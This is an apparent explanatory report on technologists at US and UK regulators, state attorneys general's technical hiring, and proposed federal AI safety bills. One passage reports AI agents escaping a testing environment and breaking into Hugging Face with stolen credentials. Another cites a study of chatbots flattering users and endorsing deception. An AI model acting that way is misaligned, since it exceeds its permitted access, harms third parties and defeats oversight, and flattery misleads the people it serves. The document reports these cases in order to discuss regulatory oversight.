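The bureau probably has very few technologists. Anyone who joined in autumn 2022 would have reached the four-year limit by autumn 2026 even without the dismissals. Those recruited in 2024 could in principle stay longer, but in May 2026 the bureau ended most remote work and told staff to move to its Washington headquarters or lose their jobs. That order would particularly affect the technologists, whom the bureau had recruited nationwide with the promise of remote work.

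In 2025, Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve, and the administration used the cut to justify its layoff plan. But Gueye (2026), the bureau's chief financial officer, told the court in *Declaration of Ngagne Jafnar Gueye* that the bureau could now afford its current staff indefinitely, partly because so many people had left.

In July 2026 Jackson put the layoff plan on hold, leaving the next decision to a new director. The hold lasts until 60 days after the Senate confirms Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive, or until 3 January 2027 if it does not confirm him. A Senate committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11 in September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate had not confirmed him on 7 December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a letter urging it to do so (*Support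 for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

### Technical hiring in the states

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can enforce its consumer protection law and often its privacy law. These offices had done technical work before, as Meyer's early job in Ohio shows, but hiring picked up in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States’ Tech Hiring Push* (2025) reported that at least six states were recruiting technologists for privacy enforcement: California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware. More state privacy laws were taking effect that year, a national privacy law looked unlikely, and it was unclear how active federal enforcers would remain. Some states set aside money for the new posts, while others had to fund them from tight budgets.

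Oregon has the clearest link to the federal teams. Its Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, said it had modelled its approach on the FTC and the CFPB after seeing how both benefited from in-house technical staff. Kirsten Hilton, a senior lawyer there, said that a technologist can, for example, read a draft demand for information and tell the lawyers whether a company could produce what they request. This can help the company too. Ron De Jesus of Transcend, which sells privacy compliance software, expected precise questions from regulators to be easier to answer than vague ones.

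Connecticut was at an earlier stage. Michele Lucan, who runs the privacy and data security section of its attorney general's office, was curious how technologists could help write more detailed settlements, and said the office was "getting there on a few cases". In Minnesota, Assistant Attorney General Caitlin Micko talked about building a team to enforce the state's law. None of the three officials gave a headcount or named a case decided by technical analysis.

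The best examples come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, a regulator separate from the state's attorney general. In 2025 it acted against the carmaker Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder. Michael Macko, its deputy director of enforcement, said that attorneys and technologists had examined how companies' systems carried out customers' privacy requests. Earlier enforcement had concentrated on privacy policies and other online documents. A lawyer can read a policy to confirm that it offers customers a way to stop the sale of their data, but checking that the opt-out button works requires pressing it and recording what the website then sends to advertisers.

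### Technologists, lawyers and outside firms

A larger privacy team does not necessarily contain more engineers. The attorneys general were also recruiting litigators, investigators, privacy analysts and auditors, and some recruits had been companies' in-house lawyers or chief privacy officers. People with these backgrounds may know a great deal about technology, but most could not test an app or audit a model themselves. All three attorney general officials Bloomberg Government quoted were lawyers. *Working with Technologists*, a guide for state enforcers that former federal technologists wrote in July 2025, includes advice for offices with no technologists (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025).

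Enforcement results are a poor guide to a state's technical staff. Texas was among the states recruiting technologists, and by November 2025 it had become a leading enforcer of privacy law, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Privacy Push May Catch Companies Off Guard* (2025), but we can't tell from this whether technologists contributed to its cases. Several states have also hired private law firms to bring large privacy suits (Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*). This gives a small state far more lawyers than it could employ, but it can also lead to disputes over who is in charge. After Oregon sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the company went to court for records of the state's dealings with outside lawyers.

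Small offices may do better to share staff. In April 2025, seven attorneys general and the California agency agreed to share information, resources and staff for privacy investigations. One good engineer could serve several states under the agreement, but it is too general to show whether any has.

So far, the hiring has had little to do with AI. In its account of the recruitment, Bloomberg Government mentioned generative AI as a subject on which technologists might help regulators and companies understand each other. The enforcement priorities it reported that November were children's online safety, data brokers, surveillance, and devices such as cars and televisions that collect data. Some of those cases may well involve AI, but the states were recruiting mainly to trace personal data.

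In August 2026 the National Association of Attorneys General sent its members a briefing on AI in legal practice and on chatbots that flatter their users. The briefing described a Stanford study that found 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions far more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. To build a case on that finding, an attorney general's office would need staff who could run similar tests on a particular company's current model.

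## Contacts between the units, and the argument that the FTC office was a model

Technologists at these agencies have had regular contact since at least 2021. Some have moved from one agency to another, and former federal officials now advise the states. The FTC and then the CMA have led an international group for technologists at regulators. There is much less evidence that one agency's technologists have worked on another's cases.

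### From the FTC to the CFPB

Erie Meyer is the clearest link between the FTC and the CFPB. She had spent nearly three and a half years at the FTC, according to MeriTalk, when she followed Rohit Chopra to the CFPB in October 2021 and became chief technologist there too. Her move therefore had more to do with her working relationship with Chopra than with any arrangement between the agencies.

It also came 16 months before the Office of Technology opened, so Meyer could not have taken the office's methods with her. Some help went from the CFPB to the FTC. When the office published a staff report on its work in 2024, the FTC thanked the CFPB's chief technologist team, among others, for helping to build its technical capacity.

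### The technologist forum of March 2024

In 2023 the FTC set up a technologist group in the International Competition Network (ICN), through which the world's competition authorities share their practices. The ICN has no binding powers, and the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, calls it an informal network in *ICN Technologist Forum* (2024). The FTC hosted the group's first meeting in Washington on 25 and 26 March 2024.

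Twenty-one agencies attended, according to the FTC. Some participants worried that control of chips, cloud computing and AI models by a few companies would harm consumers further down the chain. Others said that opaque pricing algorithms could help companies collude without detection. Participants from countries where English is not the main language complained that developers scrape their citizens' data to train models that work poorly in their languages. The agencies also compared how they organised their technologists. Some embedded them in particular units and others kept a central team, but they had similar trouble competing with industry and universities for recruits.

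Twenty-four authorities, including the FTC, the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the CMA, signed the International Competition Network's joint statement, *Building Digital Capacity to Strengthen and Support Law Enforcement Agencies*. Most of its eight findings are general advice to intervene early, combine legal, economic and technical skills, watch for new technologies, and build expertise in-house or with partners such as universities. The agencies promise only to continue expert-level discussions and share good practice. The statement sets no hiring target or budget, and it does not oblige any agency to help with another's case.

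Several US agencies issued their own statements on the same day, some of them more concrete. Nextgov's *Help wanted* reports that the CFPB aimed to embed more technologists across its main functions, and that the California Privacy Protection Agency promised to speed up its hiring. The Federal Communications Commission said it had more than doubled the staff working on privacy and data protection investigations since 2023, though it did not say how many were engineers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the National Labor Relations Board also promised to use technical skills more. The Census Bureau, which is not a regulator, described its modernisation work.

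The FTC's list of agencies that issued these statements includes only one state body, the California agency, and no state attorney general. A year later, the California agency had the best-documented state cases involving technologists. The CFPB dismissed most or all of its technologists less than eleven months after setting its goal.

### The CMA takes the chair

The FTC passed the chair of the technologist group to the CMA in 2025, according to the International Competition Network's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026). The CMA hosted a second forum in Edinburgh on 6 May 2025, the day before the ICN's annual conference. The forum was closed to outsiders, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *ICN Annual Conference in Edinburgh (#ICN25) from 7 to 9 May 2025* (2025). Competition in AI markets was still on the agenda, but much of the discussion concerned how agencies could use AI in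 their own work and whether the results would stand up in court.

Since then the group has become more active. At an online session in November 2025, agencies demonstrated a bot that answers questions about merger decisions and AI agents that look for dark patterns. The CMA also helped form four interest groups, which began work in March 2026. They cover agencies' use of AI, forensic and detection tools, algorithmic collusion, and the effects of AI on markets. The eleven authorities that co-chair them include Kenya's and the European Commission, but no American authority.

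The handover may have been routine, and the FTC is still in the ICN, which lists it among the leaders of a project on enforcement cooperation. But an agency that wants advice on building a technology unit is now more likely to get it from the CMA and its partners than from the FTC office, which started the group.

### Help for state attorneys general

In November 2025 two attorneys general, Democrat Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Republican Derek Brown of Utah, launched a national task force on AI for attorneys general. It is meant to identify emerging problems, develop basic safeguards for AI developers to follow, and give attorneys general a standing forum for coordinating their responses. The Attorney General Alliance, a nonprofit forum for attorneys general, helps to run it (Crowell & Moring, *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force*, 2025).

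OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in the attorneys general's AI task force. In its announcement, *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025), the North Carolina Department of Justice says the task force will consult experts and law enforcement but mentions no plan to hire technologists. Attorneys general without their own engineers may therefore get much of their technical information from companies they could one day investigate, a dependence that in-house technologists are supposed to reduce.

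Former federal technologists have helped the states in a different way, by writing a guide that is free for any office to copy and adapt. The guide, by Nguyen and colleagues, suggests that an office with no technologist could approach the state government's own digital service team, borrow someone from another agency or a university, or ask the volunteer organisation U.S. Digital Response to take on a project. The office could also try to interest academic researchers in its questions.

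Meyer and a co-author, the computer scientist Laura Edelson, discussed their paper on the Lawfare Daily podcast in October 2025 (Sherman, Meyer and colleagues, 2025, in *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson*). Meyer thought perhaps 20 attorneys general had some technical staff. Bloomberg Government found far fewer states, six, recruiting technologists, partly because Meyer also counted investigators who happened to have technical backgrounds. She said one person leads all the consumer protection and privacy work in many states.

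### Cooperation on cases

The agencies do work together on cases. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Report to Congress Highlighting Collaboration with State Attorneys General* (2024), the FTC sent Congress a report in April 2024 on its joint and parallel enforcement with state attorneys general, with whom it also shares a large database of consumer complaints. In January 2025 the FTC and several states sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that its software policies prevented farmers and independent mechanics from doing full repairs. The FTC also works with the European Union, Canada and others on competition cases. It challenged Nvidia's purchase of Arm, which the CMA also reviewed.

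Technologists could have helped one another in any of these matters, but the published accounts describe cooperation between agencies without mentioning their technologists. The report to Congress included ideas for sharing more expertise and technical resources with the states, which suggests that little was shared in 2024. Most documented contact between the units was about how to hire and organise technologists.

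### The case for the office as a model

The FTC presented its office as an example to others in a staff report of March 2024. According to the FTC's announcement, the report describes technological changes during the agency's first century, the structure of the new office and the work of technologists across the agency. An accompanying pocket guide contains a sample job description. The staff hoped the report would be "a starting point for agencies hoping to integrate technologists into their own work". That is a modest claim, and at least one agency, Oregon's Department of Justice, has followed the FTC's example.

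The argument begins with the fact that companies know far more about their systems than regulators do. Meyer told Lawfare about a case in which the fine depended partly on how many people had seen a web page. The lawyers were sure nobody could know, but Meyer opened her browser's developer tools and showed them the code the company used to count visitors. She also described negotiations in which a company's lawyers said certain records did not exist. A technologist could respond by asking which version control system the company used, because such systems keep a history of every change to the software. Edelson added that companies commonly keep detailed logs for months or years, so the answer to a factual question about a system almost certainly exists somewhere.

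In-house technologists can start work earlier than an expert hired for one case, and they can find cases themselves. Meyer had her team regularly propose new cases, because technologists tend to notice patterns that individual complaints do not show. She and Edelson also argued that in-house staff cost less than the alternatives, though neither gave figures.

The 24 authorities said in their joint statement that technologists are also supposed to improve remedies. Chopra said in the CFPB's announcement that technologists helped the bureau enforce existing laws as technology changed. Edelson argues that technologists improve remedies because people who do not understand how a system works see only what it currently does and miss other ways a company could run it.

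Meyer and Edelson extended the argument to AI. If a chatbot flattered its users, Meyer would ask for the company's design methods and the results of its A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. Those records could show whether the company knew a change had made the flattery worse. Edelson thought that regulators had made a serious mistake by waiting to see how social media developed, and that waiting again would let harmful and possibly illegal AI practices become entrenched.

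Meyer, Edelson and Nguyen have all held the kind of job they recommend, so they are not neutral. Meyer also did not name the agency or company in her story about the fine. Still, the examples are specific and plausible, and they make a good case for having technologists on staff. They are much weaker evidence that the FTC's central office is the best way to organise them. Meyer's stories would equally support the embedded design she chose at the CFPB.

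The main objections come mostly from the history of the units, and they apply to different parts of the argument.

### The CMA's head start

If "model" means the first unit of its kind, the model was the CMA's unit, which opened four years before the FTC's, or an even earlier one.

A defender of the FTC's office can answer that a useful example does not have to be the first. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws much like the FTC's, so an American office is easier for them to copy than a British one. The FTC also founded the ICN group, which went beyond setting an example. This reply works well for the states but less well abroad, where several of the authorities that signed the joint statement already had technology or data units. In its own account of the forum, the FTC says that team structures reflect the needs of each agency, which is hard to reconcile with a single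 model.

### Skill without new powers

Even when a technologist can work out how many people a company misled, the FTC needs legal authority to get their money back. Two weeks after it published the staff report, the agency asked Congress to restore its authority to seek refunds for defrauded consumers and to let it pursue civil penalties independently.

The gap is larger for advanced AI, because the FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive conduct does not include safety standards that a model must meet before release. In a letter to the Senate in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes. If the groups are right, better investigators would not be enough without such standards and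 audits, though the letter does not criticise the FTC's technologists.

The reply is that skilled staff can do more with existing powers. The joint statement of 2024 was largely about making better use of those powers, and the law firm Kelley Drye expected states to find creative ways to apply their consumer protection powers to AI (Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*). New powers would also require skilled staff, since an official who cannot understand a safety audit gains little from the right to demand one. Limited powers therefore restrict what the office could achieve, but they are not a reason to avoid building one.

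### Dependence on an agency's leaders

The CFPB's cuts show how quickly an agency can lose its technologists, and that those who keep their jobs may have little to do. Meyer told Lawfare that by October 2025 the CFPB had fired and reinstated its technologists several times. They were still employed, but she understood from court records that the bureau was not letting them do work such as supervising large technology companies. She said a number of technologists hired under President Biden remained at the FTC. Meyer had left both agencies by then, so she was describing them from outside.

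New leaders can also keep a team and change its purpose. Under Lina Khan, the FTC studied AI partnerships as a possible threat to competition. In a September 2025 speech in Seoul, the FTC (2025) urged competition enforcers to apply the lessons of overregulation to AI. It said AI could become the first real challenge to the largest technology companies in decades. Technologists can contribute under either approach but do not choose the cases.

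Lawyers and economists also depend on their leaders, so this is partly an objection to relying on any regulator. Permanent posts would offer more protection than the CFPB's short contracts, and the CMA's directorate has grown even as the agency has shrunk. Expertise can also survive outside the unit that developed it. The ICN group carried on under the CMA, and former federal technologists took what they had learned to the states.

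### No measured effect on cases

No study appears to have isolated the effect of technologists on case outcomes. Simply comparing cases with and without technologists would mislead, because agencies tend to assign them to the most technical cases, which are often the hardest.

Defenders can point to individual steps in an investigation. When a technologist requests version control records that the lawyers did not know about, the contribution is clear even if nobody can say how the case would otherwise have ended. Agencies could collect better evidence without a formal experiment. For example, they could record how often they had to send a company a second request because the first was badly worded, and see whether the number fell after technologists began helping with drafts.

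The ICN group plans an annual survey of its members and a machine-readable database of published competition decisions. Both might help researchers, but a survey of technologists would mainly show what they think of their own work, and decisions rarely record who did the technical analysis. For now, the claim that technologists improve results rests on examples and the judgement of people who have worked with them.

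### Consumer cases and frontier models

Expertise in consumer cases does not automatically carry over to the most advanced AI models. Edelson distinguished questions that someone can answer by reading source code from questions about a machine learning model, which may require testing the model under many conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). An FTC technologist could help request the logs and reconstruct what happened. Determining whether a model is likely to do this before it is released requires different specialists with access to the unreleased model.

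The attorneys general seem to accept this. Twenty-six of them asked Congress in September 2026 for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts in AI model safety. Jackson, who still co-leads the AI task force, was among them (Eastwood, 2026, *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations*).

Members of Congress have since proposed three major bills, none of which would give this job to the FTC. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The bills differ on who would do the testing.

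| Bill | Who would test models | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

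The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan bill that already relied on independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors of the newer SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

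The SAFE AI Act would place technical staff closest to the models. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, even if no one suspected a violation. In that respect they would resemble the CFPB's examiners more than the FTC's technologists, who usually join an investigation after something has gone wrong. The bill would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. Enforcing such a limit would require staff to measure a model's capabilities repeatedly, which is very different work from checking an advertising claim.

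Under the other two bills, outside organisations would do most of the testing, but the regulator would still need some technologists of its own to judge whether the outside evaluations are thorough. The CMA's technologists did similar work when they assessed Google's account of the Privacy Sandbox, and an agency could recruit for it using a job description like the FTC's sample.

None of the bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The FTC and the states can still use their consumer protection powers after an incident, which is the work the FTC designed its office for.
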